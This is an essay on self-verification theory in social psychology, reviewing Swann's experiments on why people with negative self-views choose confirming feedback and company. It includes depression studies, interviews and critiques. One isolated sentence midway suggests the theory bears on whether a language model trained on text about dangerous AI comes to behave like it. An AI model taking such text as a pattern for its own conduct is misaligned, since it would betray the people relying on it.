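# Self-verification theory: why negative and inaccurate self-views persist

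## Self-views and the claim that people seek to confirm them

According to self-verification theory in social psychology, people want others to see them as they see themselves, even if they think they are dull or lazy. This claim seems odd at first because most people, and much of Western psychology, assume that everybody likes praise and wants more of it. William B. Swann Jr., a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, began publishing on the theory in 1981. In *The Trouble with Change*, Swann (1997) uses it to explain why therapists often meet patients who think badly of themselves and resist change for the better.

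### What a self-view is

A self-view is a belief that a person holds about herself. Some self-views are specific, such as "I am bad at sport", and others are global, such as "I am worthless". Psychologists call a person's overall valuation of herself her self-esteem. A person's specific self-views can differ from her global ones. In three studies, Swann, Pelham and Krull (1989), in *Agreeable Fancy or Disagreeable Truth*, found that people with low self-esteem, like those with high self-esteem, preferred feedback about their positive self-views to feedback about their negative ones. People with low self-esteem evidently have some positive self-views. People with high self-esteem seek unfavourable feedback about their flaws, according to Swann's short encyclopaedia entry, *Self-Verification*.

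A test of the theory has to use feedback about the same trait as the self-view being measured. In *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy*, Kwang and Swann (2010) dropped from their main analysis a study that had asked participants about their social skills and then looked at their performance on a spatial task. Someone who thinks she has poor social skills may have no opinion of her spatial ability, in which case no result on the task could confirm or contradict a self-view.

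The usual view is that people get these beliefs from other people. The American sociologist Charles Horton Cooley gave this view its best-known form in *The Looking-Glass Self* (1902). He distinguished three elements in a person's idea of himself: how he imagines he appears to someone else, how he imagines that person judges the appearance, and a resulting feeling such as pride or mortification. Cooley thought the mirror a slightly poor comparison, since a mirror passes no judgement and it matters a good deal whose judgement we imagine. For example, we are ashamed to seem cowardly in front of a brave man. The philosopher George Herbert Mead thought the self depended on others even more deeply. In *Mind, Self and Society* (1934), he held that a self arises in a social process, among individuals who take part in some cooperative activity.

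Swann adopted this idea and added to it. In *Identity Negotiation*, Swann (1987) says that children gradually form self-views from their own behaviour, other people's reactions to them, and how their performances compare with those of others. They become more certain of these views as evidence accumulates, and negative evidence leads to negative self-views. Ashokkumar and Swann, in *The Saboteur Within*, give the example of Tara Westover, who wrote in her memoir *Educated* that praise from a professor "was a poison to me". Years of abuse by family members had convinced her that she was worthless.

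Westover's self-view was both negative and false, but a self-view can be one without the other. An office manager who thinks of herself as disorganised has a negative and accurate self-view if her files are in chaos and she misses deadlines. If she has never missed a deadline, her self-view is negative and inaccurate. A man who thinks he is a fine driver but has crashed three cars has a positive and inaccurate self-view, and a good surgeon who knows she is good has a positive and accurate one. The theory treats all four alike. Swann writes that once people are confident of a self-view, they work to confirm it, whether it is "well-founded or misplaced".

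Self-verification theory holds that people seek evaluations that fit their self-views. Swann and colleagues call such feedback "subjectively accurate", meaning that it seems accurate to the person receiving it. If Ruth thinks she is bad at planning and dismisses a compliment on it, she believes she is being honest, and she would feel the same whether or not she deserved the compliment. A preference for unfavourable feedback is therefore not evidence that someone wants the truth or that their self-view is wrong. The typical experiment sorts people by whether their self-views are negative and does not establish whether those views are mistaken.

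### From Lecky to Swann

The idea predates the term "self-verification". Prescott Lecky, a psychologist who taught at Columbia University, died in 1941, and his former students published his notes and lectures as *Self-Consistency* in 1945. In *From Self Psychology to Moral Philosophy*, the philosopher J. David Velleman (2009) reads Lecky as deriving every human motive from a single epistemic one, the need to live in a world that one can understand. On this reading, a person's conception of himself is at the centre of that world because it is the most constant thing in his experience. Soffer (1999), in *Kelly and Lecky*, quotes passages in which Lecky concluded that a value that clashes with a person's valuation of himself "meets with resistance", and that he will probably reject it unless the whole system reorganises itself.

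Lecky's favourite example seems to have been a boy who could not spell. Spencer Heath made pencil notes on it around 1934, apparently from a lecture or book of Lecky's. The boy, he wrote, "decided he was a poor speller and so he is true to himself". According to the notes, bad spellers spell badly only in their native language, and this boy would have misspelled every word if his idea of himself had not clashed with other things he valued. The notes are rough, their transcription is uncertain, and the claim about foreign languages would need a good deal of checking. But the example already raises Swann's puzzle, because the boy's errors are no longer evidence for his belief about himself but a way of living up to it.

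Lecky was out of step with the experimental mainstream of his time, which Muzafer Sherif's 1968 encyclopaedia article *Self Concept* describes as a psychology that "had banished the self". Consistency became a popular idea by a different route. In 1957 Leon Festinger published the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people find inconsistency among their own beliefs unpleasant and act to remove it, and such theories flourished in the 1960s. Paul Secord and Carl Backman applied the idea to relationships in 1965. They argued that a person's idea of himself, his conduct and the way others treat him tend towards agreement, partly because he chooses and influences the people around him. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Cognitive Consistency Theories*, virtually nobody did research on these theories in the 1970s, because theories built on motives and feelings had gone out of fashion.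 That is fair enough for the broader programme but too strong for dissonance, which continued as a theory of attitude change.

Swann came to the subject through his graduate work with Mark Snyder on behavioural confirmation, in which one person's expectation leads another to behave as expected. Swann (2005) recalls in *The self and identity negotiation* that people whom others took to be hostile grew aggressive in their experiments, and people whom others took to be bright began to perform brilliantly. But some participants had their own ideas about who they were and resisted the label, and their resistance turned his attention to the people being judged. In 1981 Swann and Stephen Read published two papers reporting experiments on how people look for, attend to and remember feedback that fits their self-views, and in 1983 Swann set out the theory in a book chapter. He credits Lecky with the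 central idea, but Lecky wanted one motive to explain everything, whereas Swann proposed a motive that competes with others.

### Two reasons for wanting a stable self-view

Swann gives both epistemic and pragmatic reasons why someone who thinks badly of herself would want to keep that view.

The epistemic reason is that people use their self-views to predict how others will respond and to make sense of what happens to them. A self-view is therefore less like one belief among many than like the "lens" through which a person sees the rest. Changing a central self-view would mean reorganising many other beliefs, and Swann thinks people resist change for that reason. An evaluation that fits is reassuring even when it is unkind, because it is a sign that they understand their world. Swann also makes a more modest point that does not depend on a need for security. People generally find evidence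 that supports their existing beliefs more trustworthy and easier to process than evidence against them, and participants in one of Swann's studies with Read thought they could learn more about themselves from confirming information. This bias in weighing evidence would affect beliefs on any subject, and critics have questioned whether the theory needs a special motive in addition to it.

The pragmatic reason is to get along with others. Ruth's colleagues have learned to send her reminders and keep the originals of important documents, and they expect her to stay disorganized. If she suddenly presents herself as very organized, she upsets the expectations they have settled into. Swann adds a second practical reason, which is that people who know they lack an ability may hold on to that knowledge to avoid situations in which they would fail miserably.

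Avoiding failure is a good reason to keep a negative self-view that is accurate, but a poor reason to keep a false one, since a person who wrongly believes she cannot do arithmetic gains nothing by avoiding it. Predictability and smooth interactions are reasons that apply just as well to false self-views, provided that the people around her share the mistake. The explanation of why false self-views persist therefore has to rest on these two reasons.

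Ashokkumar and Swann cite William Thompson, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, whose memory loss was so severe that he forgot who he was and could no longer sustain meaningful relationships. They suggest that human evolution favoured mechanisms that keep identities stable. Thompson's case illustrates that a person needs some stable idea of herself. It does not show that Ruth would lose much by exchanging "disorganised" for "organised", since she would then have a stable self-view again, and a nicer one. For that, Swann needs the further premise that the change itself is harmful, and more so the more a person relies on the self-view. Swann accepts this implication and predicts that people defend a self-view more vigorously the more certain they are of it. This prediction is helpful because it makes the theory possible to disprove.

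Self-verification theory does not require that people enjoy hearing bad things about themselves. Swann accepts that having a negative self-view confirmed hurts, but suggests that not having it confirmed may hurt more. In one experiment, a participant with low self-esteem chose an unfavourable evaluator over a favourable one, and then said that the favourable evaluation sounded good but that the other evaluator "seems to know more about me".

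### Why most people cannot test the theory

The rival idea, self-enhancement, is that people seek or prefer favourable evaluations whatever their self-view. Kwang and Swann trace it to Gordon Allport, who asserted in 1937 that humans have a vital need to view themselves positively. Some of its recent defenders hold that this need takes precedence over all competing needs. They can cite hundreds of studies in which people prefer praise to criticism.

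Most of those studies cannot show which theory is right because most people have fairly positive self-views. If a man who thinks he is intelligent is told that he is, the remark both flatters him and confirms his self-view, so both theories predict that he will like it. The predictions differ for a man who thinks he is stupid. Self-enhancement theory predicts that he will prefer someone who calls him clever, while self-verification theory predicts that he will prefer someone who agrees that he is stupid. Researchers therefore need to measure participants' self-views and include people whose self-views are negative.

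People with positive self-views can still help test the claim. Someone who thinks well of herself overall may think badly of her singing, and on that topic she is as good a test case as anyone. Swann also reports that people with moderately positive self-views withdraw from spouses who rate them exceptionally highly, which is hard to explain if more praise is always better.

In the usual experiment, researchers compare how people with positive and negative self-views respond to favourable and unfavourable evaluations. Kwang and Swann interpret a main effect of evaluation, in which people on average prefer favourable evaluations, as self-enhancement. They interpret an interaction, in which people with positive self-views have a stronger preference for favourable evaluations than people with negative self-views, as self-verification.

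Suppose that people with positive self-views rate their wish to meet a favourable evaluator at 8 out of 10 and an unfavourable one at 2, while people with negative self-views give ratings of 6 and 5. The favourable evaluator gets the higher average rating, 7 against 3.5, and the preference is much stronger in the first group. Supporters of either theory can cite this result. Now suppose the second group gives ratings of 4 and 7 instead. Its members prefer the unfavourable evaluator, which contradicts the claim that everyone prefers praise, yet the favourable evaluator still has the higher average across both groups, 6 against 4.5. Readers who see the phrase "evidence for self-verification" should therefore check whether people with negative self-views preferred the unfavourable evaluator or only had a weaker preference for the favourable one.

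An unfavourable evaluation may carry a risk that the relationship will end, and people whom others abandon get no confirmation from them either. Kwang and Swann therefore expect people with negative self-views to seek confirmation only where it does not put them in danger of being left. This is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because whenever such people prefer praise, the preference can be attributed to the risk of rejection. The prediction is testable only if researchers assess that risk independently of the choice people make.

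### One compliment, four explanations

Ruth, who still thinks of herself as disorganised, has just run the firm's annual conference. A new colleague tells her that she is the best organiser he has ever worked with.

If she is motivated by self-enhancement, she is delighted. She brings up the conference again at lunch and hopes to work with this man next year. She reacts this way whatever she thinks of her own planning.

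Suppose a man compliments a woman on how well she organised an event, but she thinks of herself as disorganised. Self-verification theory predicts that the compliment will make her uneasy because it is disconfirming feedback, an evaluation that contradicts her self-view. She will try to persuade him that she is disorganised, telling him that her deputy did the real work and mentioning the invoices she lost in March. She would also rather plan the next event with someone who knows to check her lists. If she thought of herself as well organised, the theory predicts that she would accept the compliment gladly.

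In behavioural confirmation, the influence runs the other way, from the colleague's belief to Ruth's conduct. Because he thinks she is organised, he hands her the department's calendar, asks her advice on schedules and never sends reminders. Within a few months she is keeping lists and answering on time. Acting on his expectation has made it come true, and would have done so even if it was wrong at first. The two names are easy to confuse because both processes confirm a belief, but in behavioural confirmation the belief is the observer's. Swann argues that the outcome between Ruth and her colleague should depend on how sure each of them is.

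Cognitive dissonance can arise without the colleague. Ruth believes that she is disorganised, but she knows that she has just run a conference without a hitch. In Festinger's original formulation, two cognitions are dissonant when the opposite of one follows from the other. The resulting discomfort is something Ruth could feel on her own, and she can relieve it by deciding that she was lucky or that she is rather well organised after all. Festinger's theory does not specify in advance which belief will change. Swann's theory predicts that people will keep their self-views, at least firmly held ones, and change the evidence or their company instead. Elliot Aronson's 1968 revision of dissonance theory, which made the self-concept one of the conflicting cognitions, is closer to Swann's theory, and Swann cites it.

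The theory also bears on the newer question of whether a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) trained on a lot of text about dangerous AI will come to behave like the AI in that text.

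## How people with negative self-views choose feedback and company

Psychologists test self-verification theory by offering people a choice between two evaluators. The experimenter measures a participant's self-views with a questionnaire, sometimes weeks ahead, then tells her that two strangers have each formed an impression of her from her answers or a short meeting. She reads both impressions, one favourable and one unfavourable, and says which stranger she would like to meet or whose full assessment she would like to read.

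In fact nobody has evaluated her. In the simplest version, the experimenter writes both impressions beforehand and shows the same pair to everyone. The impressions are invented because a real critic might differ from a real admirer in other ways, such as being more observant. When everyone reads the same two texts, any difference between the choices of people with negative self-views and those with positive ones has to come from the participants.

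In an experiment that Swann published with Alan Stein-Seroussi and Brian Giesler in 1992, people with positive self-views preferred to meet the favourable evaluator, and people with negative self-views preferred the unfavourable one. By 1997 Swann had counted more than a dozen replications in different laboratories, with men and women choosing alike, though he is an author of four of the five papers he cites as examples. When Kwang and Swann pooled the same experiments, they also found plenty of evidence that people like praise.

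### Strengths and weaknesses in the same person

Most people have both good and bad opinions of themselves. Before their 1989 experiments, Swann and colleagues asked 486 undergraduates to rate themselves against other students their age on intellectual ability, social skills, sport, looks, and art and music, from 1 (the bottom 5%) to 10 (the top 5%). Of the students with very low self-esteem, 80% rated themselves positively on at least one trait, and 65% of those with very high self-esteem rated themselves negatively on at least one. A student's rating on one trait only weakly predicted their rating on another, with an average correlation of about 0.2.

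This made it possible to ask what the same person wants to hear about her best trait and her worst. In the first experiment, 43 women answered questions for a computer that supposedly analysed personalities. To make this convincing, the computer made processing noises and printed further questions that the researchers had prepared in advance. The researchers then told each woman that she would have time to see only part of the analysis, and she ranked the five traits by how much she wanted to hear about them. For each trait, she also chose two of six questions for the computer to answer. Three of the six invited praise ("What is this person's greatest asset at sports and games?") and three invited criticism.

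The main analysis covered the 20 women who had rated their best trait at 6 or above and their worst at 4 or below. Half of them put their best trait at the top of the ranking, and only 5% put their worst trait there. On the questions, they asked for an average of 1.30 favourable and 0.70 unfavourable answers about their best trait, and 0.75 favourable and 1.25 unfavourable answers about their worst. They therefore wanted to hear mainly about their strengths, but leaned towards criticism when the subject was a weakness.

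The preference was small, half a question out of two. It disappeared when the researchers included all the women, who on average asked for one favourable and one unfavourable answer about their worst trait. That is partly because 29% of the women thought even their worst trait was fairly good, and the theory does not predict that such people will look for criticism. But the researchers also concluded that people prefer unfavourable feedback only when their self-views are clearly negative, not just slightly so. They connect this with how certain people are of their self-views, since people tend to be surer of extreme opinions. This means many people who think rather poorly of themselves on some point would still choose favourable feedback.

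A woman who asks about her largest problem in sport may simply want to improve. Swann and colleagues reply that someone who wanted to improve or to reduce her uncertainty would ask most about traits she is unsure of, whereas other studies had found that people seek confirmation more for the self-views they are sure of. This reply is reasonable on uncertainty but weaker on improvement, because people can be quite sure of a fault they want to correct.

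People may also not care what a computer thinks of them, so the researchers repeated the study with 48 pairs of first-year roommates, telling each student that the feedback would come from their roommate at the end of the semester. The pattern was the same. Students who asked for more favourable feedback also had roommates who were keener to keep living with them, but this correlation cannot show that asking for criticism drives a roommate away.

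The third experiment offered a choice of company. Four strangers of the same sex introduced themselves to one another and then rated one another. Each participant received three invented ratings, supposedly from the other three. One evaluator praised the trait the participant thought was her best, another praised the trait she thought was her worst, and another criticised that worst trait. The criticism matched the participant's own earlier rating exactly. Of the 44 students recruited, 26 had a suitable pair of traits and usable data, and they compared the evaluators two at a time:

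| Choice | Preferred | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for best trait or criticism of worst trait | Praise for best trait | 84.6% (22 of 26) |
| Praise for best trait or praise for worst trait | Praise for best trait | 84.6% (22 of 26) |
| Criticism of worst trait or praise for worst trait | Criticism of worst trait | 61.5% (16 of 26) |

In the middle row, both evaluators gave the participant the same high score, so someone who only wanted praise should have had no preference about which one to meet. Most participants preferred the one who praised the trait they themselves thought deserved praise. They may also have cared more about that trait, which would produce the same preference.

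The last row sets praise directly against confirmation, and here the evidence is thin. If all 26 participants had chosen by coin toss, 16 or more would have picked the critic about one time in six. The researchers also asked how strong each preference was, and a test on those ratings came closer to statistical significance but did not reach it (p = 0.069). This experiment is not enough to support the theory on its own, but it agrees with the other two while using a different measure.

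Swann and colleagues doubt that looking for friends who appreciate their strengths works well in practice for people with low self-esteem. Qualities such as likability are hard to avoid because they come up in nearly every relationship. People who notice one fault in a friend also tend to think less of that friend in general. Someone with many negative self-views may therefore have to choose between people who generally think well of her and people who generally think badly of her.

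### The depression studies

People with depression often have negative self-views. *Self-Verification in Clinical Depression* (Giesler, Josephs and Swann, 1996) summarises four studies that Swann, Wenzlaff, Krull and Pelham published in 1992. The researchers used a short version of the Beck Depression Inventory, a symptom questionnaire, to classify college students as depressed or low in mood. The depressed students leaned more than other students towards evaluators who had judged them unfavourably. In one study, participants with negative self-views said they were happy after praise and sad and upset after criticism, but when offered more feedback, they asked for the unfavourable kind.

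They disliked criticism and asked for more anyway, which fits Swann's view that confirmation can hurt and still be preferred.

In the standard experiment, participants must choose one of two evaluators, so they might pick the critic only to avoid an admirer who has misjudged them. In a companion paper, also from 1992, Swann, Wenzlaff and Tafarodi let participants choose an unrelated experiment instead. Depressed participants preferred meeting the critic to the unrelated experiment, and preferred the unrelated experiment to meeting the admirer. They were therefore seeking out the critic as well as avoiding the admirer.

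In a follow-up, mildly depressed participants were more likely to ask about their weaknesses after receiving praise than after receiving criticism. A plausible explanation is that the praise unsettled them and they were looking for something to counter it. If low mood simply drew people to negative information, praise should have made them less likely to ask.

Jill Hooley and John Richters objected that a high score on a questionnaire is not a diagnosis of depression. Students who are a bit low might be well enough to take an interest in their faults, while people made miserable by a full depressive disorder might want praise much more. Giesler and colleagues designed their study to answer this objection. They recruited students and people who replied to newspaper advertisements, and an interviewer used a standard clinical interview to check that each member of the depressed group met the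 criteria for current major depression. The researchers excluded nine people recruited for that group who did not meet them.

Each participant heard that two graduate students were writing personality profiles of her as a training exercise, and that because of a scheduling error she would have time to read only one. To help her choose, she saw a short summary of each. The favourable summary described someone well adjusted, self-confident and happy, and the unfavourable one someone unhappy, unconfident and uncomfortable around others. She chose one, then rated from 1 to 11 how much she wanted to read each profile and how accurate she found each summary.

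| Group | People | Chose the unfavourable profile | Accuracy of unfavourable / favourable summary | Wish to read unfavourable / favourable profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High self-esteem | 20 | 25% | 2.5 / 9.7 | 8.4 / 9.4 |
| Low self-esteem, not depressed | 25 | 64% | 6.5 / 6.6 | 8.6 / 8.2 |
| Clinically depressed | 28 | 82% | 7.9 / 5.7 | 9.9 / 7.9 |

The results went against Hooley and Richters's conjecture. People with a diagnosis chose the unfavourable profile more often than anyone else. They also wanted feedback about as much as people with high self-esteem did, and somewhat more than people with low self-esteem did. This counts against another objection to the earlier work, that people with a diagnosis were too apathetic to care.

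The middle group is harder to interpret. Its members had almost the same self-esteem scores as the depressed group, 20.4 against 18.8 on a scale from 0 to 40, yet they were less drawn to the unfavourable profile (64% against 82%). That difference fell just short of statistical significance, so there may be little to explain. But a score of 20 is the middle of the scale. "Low self-esteem" here means low for a university student, and someone who thinks she is middling could recognise herself in either summary. As a group, these participants did rate the two summaries as equally accurate.

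Eleven people in the middle group thought the unfavourable summary was more accurate, and all eleven chose the unfavourable profile. Another eleven thought the favourable summary was more accurate, and eight of them chose the favourable profile. This fits the theory's claim that people choose feedback according to how well it matches their view of themselves, and that overall self-esteem affects the choice only through that match. However, participants rated accuracy after choosing, so those who had just picked the unfavourable profile had a reason to tell themselves and the experimenter that it was the accurate one.

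The study is good evidence that depressed people choose feedback that confirms a negative self-view, but it gives no evidence that they would do so if the self-view were mistaken. The unfavourable summary described an unhappy and unconfident person, and the researchers had selected the depressed group for being unhappy and thinking little of themselves. They acknowledge that the summary may have seemed more accurate to these participants because it was. The researchers also had no comparison group with a different disorder, so they could not separate the effect of depression from that of the anxiety that often comes with it.

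Depressed participants wanted feedback on their best trait, but less than others did, a result that goes beyond what the theory predicts. Before seeing the summaries, participants ranked the same five traits as in the 1989 studies by how much they wanted feedback on each. Among people with high self-esteem, 58% put their best trait first, compared with 48% of the low self-esteem group and 36% of the depressed group. Both self-verification and self-enhancement should make people want praise for a trait they already think is good, but something about depression seems to weaken that desire.

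### Less praise, not contempt

The 82% figure makes depressed participants' preference for criticism look stronger than their ratings suggest. As the last column of the table shows, they were quite keen to read the favourable profile, rating their interest at 7.9 out of 11, and they rated the unfavourable one two points higher. Because they could read only one, this moderate difference in interest led a large majority to choose the unfavourable profile.

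In *Is Identity Per Se Irrelevant?* (2009), Aiden Gregg, a psychologist at the University of Southampton and a critic of the theory, points to a similar pattern in the 1992 studies. Swann, Wenzlaff, Krull and Pelham asked participants how they would ideally like good friends and dating partners to see them. Gregg reports that depressed people wanted to be seen less positively than cheerful people did, "although never actually negatively". In the companion paper, too, participants' wish to meet either evaluator seldom fell below moderate.

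Gregg points out that wanting less admiration than other people want is different from wanting to be despised. In an invented example, 1 on a scale means that a friend thinks someone is hopeless, 5 is neutral, and 9 means that the friend thinks they are wonderful. If cheerful people want an 8 and depressed people want a 6, the depressed group wants less admiration, but both groups want to be liked. A researcher could truthfully report that depressed people "prefer to be seen more negatively", and a reader could easily take this to mean that they want their friends to despise them.

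A wish to be rated a 6 is also easier to understand than a wish to be rated a 2. A friend who thinks you are wonderful will expect a lot of you, and Swann and colleagues mention extravagant demands as one reason people would want to correct an overly high appraisal. Someone who doubts she could live up to an 8 may be more comfortable with a friend who expects a 6.

When choosing an evaluator, many participants with negative self-views picked one who had evaluated them unfavourably, even though a favourable one was available. But they were only choosing a stranger to meet once, or a document to read. Curiosity about an evaluation that sounds accurate could be enough to explain this choice, but it would not be a good reason to live with the evaluator.

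### Praise appeals first

Swann proposes that people with negative self-views can like praise yet choose criticism because the two preferences work at different speeds. To like a compliment, a person only has to recognise it as one. Ashokkumar and Swann point out a similar ability in infants, who already prefer smiling faces and approving tones of voice at about five months. To find out whether the compliment confirms her self-view, the person also has to recall that self-view and compare the two. This takes more thought, so the preference for confirmation should arise later and be easier to disrupt.

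In recordings of participants who thought aloud while choosing, even those with negative self-views tended to like the favourable evaluation at first. A stronger test is to limit the time for reflection and see whether the choice changes. In 1990, Swann, Hixon, Stein-Seroussi and Gilbert asked people with positive and negative self-views to choose between a favourable and an unfavourable evaluator, and made some of them decide in a hurry. The hurried participants chose the favourable evaluator whatever their self-view. People with negative self-views showed their usual preference for the unfavourable evaluator only when they had time to reflect.

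Time pressure may make people anxious or careless as well as cutting short a comparison. The researchers therefore also had participants rehearse a phone number while they chose, because rehearsal uses up the attention that a comparison would need. People with negative self-views again turned towards the favourable evaluator. When they no longer had to rehearse the number, they switched to the evaluator who confirmed their self-view.

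That reversal is the best part of the evidence, because the same people chose differently within one session while the evaluations and their self-views stayed the same. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that people with low self-esteem lack a normal desire for praise, since they showed that desire when they were too distracted to think. The effect is still only a tendency. Swann wrote in his 1997 summary that the distracted participants were "less inclined" to choose the unfavourable evaluator, not that all of them chose the favourable one.

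The experiments also fit poorly with Swann's remark in the same article that the wish for confirmation may influence people without their awareness. It may do so in other settings, but in these experiments it affected people's choices only when they had enough time and attention to spare.

The experiments establish that people with negative self-views are drawn first to the flattering evaluator and choose the critic once they have time to think. One can accept this order without accepting Swann's account of why they end up with the critic. People can tell from the words alone that an evaluation is flattering, but they need time to judge whether it is true of them, so a hurried person has to go by the flattery. The later choice of the critic could come from a wish for confirmation, as Swann thinks, or simply from asking whether the compliment is true.

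Swann has also proposed a third step, in which people weigh the advantages and disadvantages of their options and may overrule their preference for confirmation. Ruth might decide that the admiring colleague doesn't understand her but would be useful to her career, and accept his invitation. People surely do reason like this, but a three-step account can explain almost any choice afterwards, because someone who picks the admirer could have either stopped at the first step or gone on to the third. The two-step account avoids this problem when researchers control participants' time and attention, because they can then use it to predict who will choose whom.

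Outside the laboratory, people can usually think a compliment over for as long as they like. Ruth may be delighted when her colleague calls her the best organiser he has ever worked with, but by the evening she may have remembered her mistakes with the invoices and begun to doubt him.

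## How people correct others' impressions and discount feedback that does not fit

People cannot always choose who evaluates them. Ruth's colleague complimented her organising without being asked. She can argue with him or privately decide that he is wrong, but the compliment will affect her mood either way. Psychologists have mostly studied these reactions separately, each in a single laboratory session.

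### Arguing back

In 1982, Swann and Hill had participants who saw themselves as either dominant or submissive play a game with a partner who was secretly working for the experimenters. The two took turns as "leader" and "assistant". During a break, the experimenter asked them to decide who would lead the next set of games, and the partner then told the participant either that she seemed dominant or that she seemed submissive.

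Participants let their partner's remark pass when it matched how they saw themselves. When it contradicted that view, Swann recalls, those who could reply objected strongly and tried to show that the partner had misjudged them. Afterwards they rated themselves much as they had before, while those who could not reply moved their self-ratings towards the partner's description.

So people do not automatically dismiss disconfirming feedback. Replying protected the self-view, though the experiment does not show why. A participant who argues hears her own reasons for thinking that she is dominant, and she also behaves dominantly while she argues, which gives her more evidence. It may also matter that she has challenged the remark. Swann and Hill distinguished temporary changes in self-ratings from lasting ones, and a rating that changes just after a remark could easily change back by the evening.

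Kaufman (1989), in *Toward a Resolution of Self-Enhancement and Self-Consistency Processes*, objected to the use of dominance and submissiveness as the traits. Neither is clearly more desirable, since a dominant person may seem pushy and a submissive one cowardly. A participant who rejects the wrong label is therefore not rejecting praise. She may even think her own trait is the more attractive one, in which case she is defending a flattering opinion of herself.

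Kaufman tested this by repeating part of the experiment and adding a reason to prefer one trait. She measured dominance in 200 women students and ran the session with 80 from the top and bottom thirds. Half read that dominance was socially desirable and predicted success, and the other half read the same about submissiveness. The women then shifted their behaviour and self-ratings towards the trait they had read was desirable, regardless of how they had seen themselves beforehand.

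This was a master's thesis with about ten women in each combination of conditions, so it is weak evidence on its own. Telling people that a trait brings success and then asking whether they have it also encourages them to say they do. Brotzeller, in a dissertation covering nine studies of how feedback changes self-views, concluded that participants' guesses about what researchers wanted to hear played a part under specific conditions but did not fully explain the changes. Still, Kaufman's objection limits what the dominance experiment can show about Ruth. Being organised is plainly better than being disorganised, so Ruth, unlike Swann and Hill's participants, gives something up if she argues with her colleague.

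More recent work with larger samples suggests that disconfirming feedback often does get through. In four studies with 1,438 people, Brotzeller and Gollwitzer (2024), in *Exploring Asymmetries in Self-Concept Change After Discrepant Feedback*, found that the further feedback was from a person's self-view, the more the self-view changed. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that people simply repel what does not fit, because the worst-fitting feedback ought then to have the least effect. They also found that feedback worse than the self-view moved it more than feedback that was better, whether or not people thought they could improve on the trait. (The first study measured only intentions to change, but the other three measured actual change.)

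The second finding may help explain why negative self-views last. If criticism moves people further than praise does, the self-view of a person who thinks badly of herself will worsen easily and recover slowly, even if she never disputes what others say about her. The finding is also the opposite of what one would expect if people accepted evaluations mainly because they were flattering.

### When an interviewer has already decided

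Ruth's colleague will also act on his own beliefs. In the four studies in *Hypothesis-Testing Processes in Social Interaction*, Snyder and Swann (1978) asked women to choose interview questions to find out whether a stranger was an extravert or, for other participants, an introvert. The women mostly planned to ask about behaviour that would support the idea they had been given. Someone checking for extraversion, for example, would ask about times when the stranger was outgoing, and nearly everyone can think of a few.

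Questions like these push the other person towards the expected answer. This is one route to the behavioural confirmation that Snyder and Swann (1978), in *Behavioral Confirmation in Social Interaction*, found when people expected a partner to be hostile. Labato, Charoensap-Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Personality and False Expectations in Interviews*, found that the effect also occurs online. They paired 122 people for mock interviews and gave the interviewers false information about how friendly the interviewees were, and the expectations came true.

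Swann and Robin Ely tested the two processes against each other in 1984. They falsely led each interviewer to expect an extravert when the interviewee thought of herself as an introvert, or the reverse. They made some interviewers confident of this belief and others less so. The interviewees were either sure or unsure of how extraverted they were. The interviewers then asked leading questions, such as "Do you like to go to lively parties?"

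| | Interviewee sure of her self-view | Interviewee unsure of her self-view |
|---|---|---|
| **Interviewer sure of his expectation** | Self-view prevailed | Interviewer's expectation prevailed |
| **Interviewer unsure of his expectation** | Self-view prevailed | Self-view prevailed |

Behavioural confirmation prevailed in only one of the four combinations, when a confident interviewer questioned an unsure interviewee. These interviewees generally gave answers that fitted the interviewer's belief and contradicted their self-views. Interviewees who were sure of their self-views resisted the questions however confident the interviewer was, and brought the interviewer round to their view. This pattern follows from Swann's prediction about certainty.

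The interviewees could have produced this result without wanting to defend their self-views. A woman who is sure she is an introvert probably does dislike lively parties, so she only has to answer truthfully when asked about them. A woman who is unsure probably likes some parties and not others, so an honest answer can lean either way, and a leading question is enough to sway it. The researchers assigned the interviewers' confidence but could only measure the interviewees' certainty, so the two kinds of interviewee may have differed in other ways as well, including how they usually behave at parties.

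A person's aims in a conversation matter too. In *Target complicity in the confirmation and disconfirmation*, Biesanz and colleagues staged job interviews and encouraged some applicants to be deferential and others to be challenging and pursue their own agenda. The deferential applicants inadvertently lived up to their interviewers' expectations, and the effect carried over into a second interview. The challenging applicants overturned negative expectations by volunteering favourable information about themselves, even when the questions left them little room. Because the expectations they resisted were unflattering, they may have wanted to look good rather than to be known accurately. But the experiment shows that the outcome of an interview can depend on something other than certainty, and that researchers can change that outcome with an instruction.

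Swann thinks that self-views usually win outside the laboratory as well. He cites a study in which he and Shawn McNulty followed college students over a semester. The students tended to bring their roommates to see them as they saw themselves, and their self-views moved less towards their roommates' first impressions. A study of MBA students working in groups gave the same result. These studies are good evidence that others come to share people's self-views, but weaker evidence that people try to make this happen. A roommate who spends a semester with a shy person will learn that she is shy. Because people know a lot about themselves, others who get to know them will often come to agree with them without being persuaded.

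### Reading, remembering and drawing out reactions

In the first of Swann and Read's 1981 experiments, people who saw themselves as likeable or dislikeable could read what someone had said about them. Swann reports that participants spent longest reading when they expected the remarks to match their self-view, whether that view was positive or negative.

Reading time is a doubtful measure of what people want. Kaufman suggested that someone with a negative self-view might dwell on criticism because she needs longer to find a reason to reject it. Curiosity is another possible reason. In one of Kaufman's experiments, 30 women each received four likability scores, supposedly from judges behind a one-way mirror: 59%, 68%, 84% and 93%. When asked which judge they would like to meet, 21 chose the one who had given the lowest score. They thought that score was the least accurate and said they were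 curious about it.

Curiosity about bad news does not explain Swann and Read's result very well. If it had been the main influence, everyone would have lingered over expected criticism, but people who thought themselves likeable lingered over expected praise. They may have been savouring compliments while people who thought themselves dislikeable were working out how to reject insults, but Swann's theory accounts for both patterns with a single explanation.

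In another experiment, Swann and Read tested what people remembered of an evaluation. According to Swann, people with positive self-views remembered more favourable than unfavourable statements, and people with negative self-views did the reverse. But Kaufman reports that the participants who disliked themselves did not remember significantly more negative statements than positive ones. If she is right, people with negative self-views lacked the bias towards favourable statements that other people had. This is a weaker claim than Swann's, but it would still matter, because someone who remembers praise and criticism about equally will have less reason to revise a low opinion of herself than someone who forgets the criticism.

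What people remember can also depend on what they would like to be. *In Search of Information That Confirms a Desired Self-Perception* describes research that led some participants to believe that extraversion brings success and others to believe that introversion does, then gave them all false feedback about both traits. In a surprise test, participants remembered the feedback about the "successful" trait more accurately. Because the researchers chose which trait would seem desirable, participants' existing self-views cannot easily explain the difference. An ordinary memory test cannot separate the influence of self-views from that of desires in people who think they already have the trait they want.

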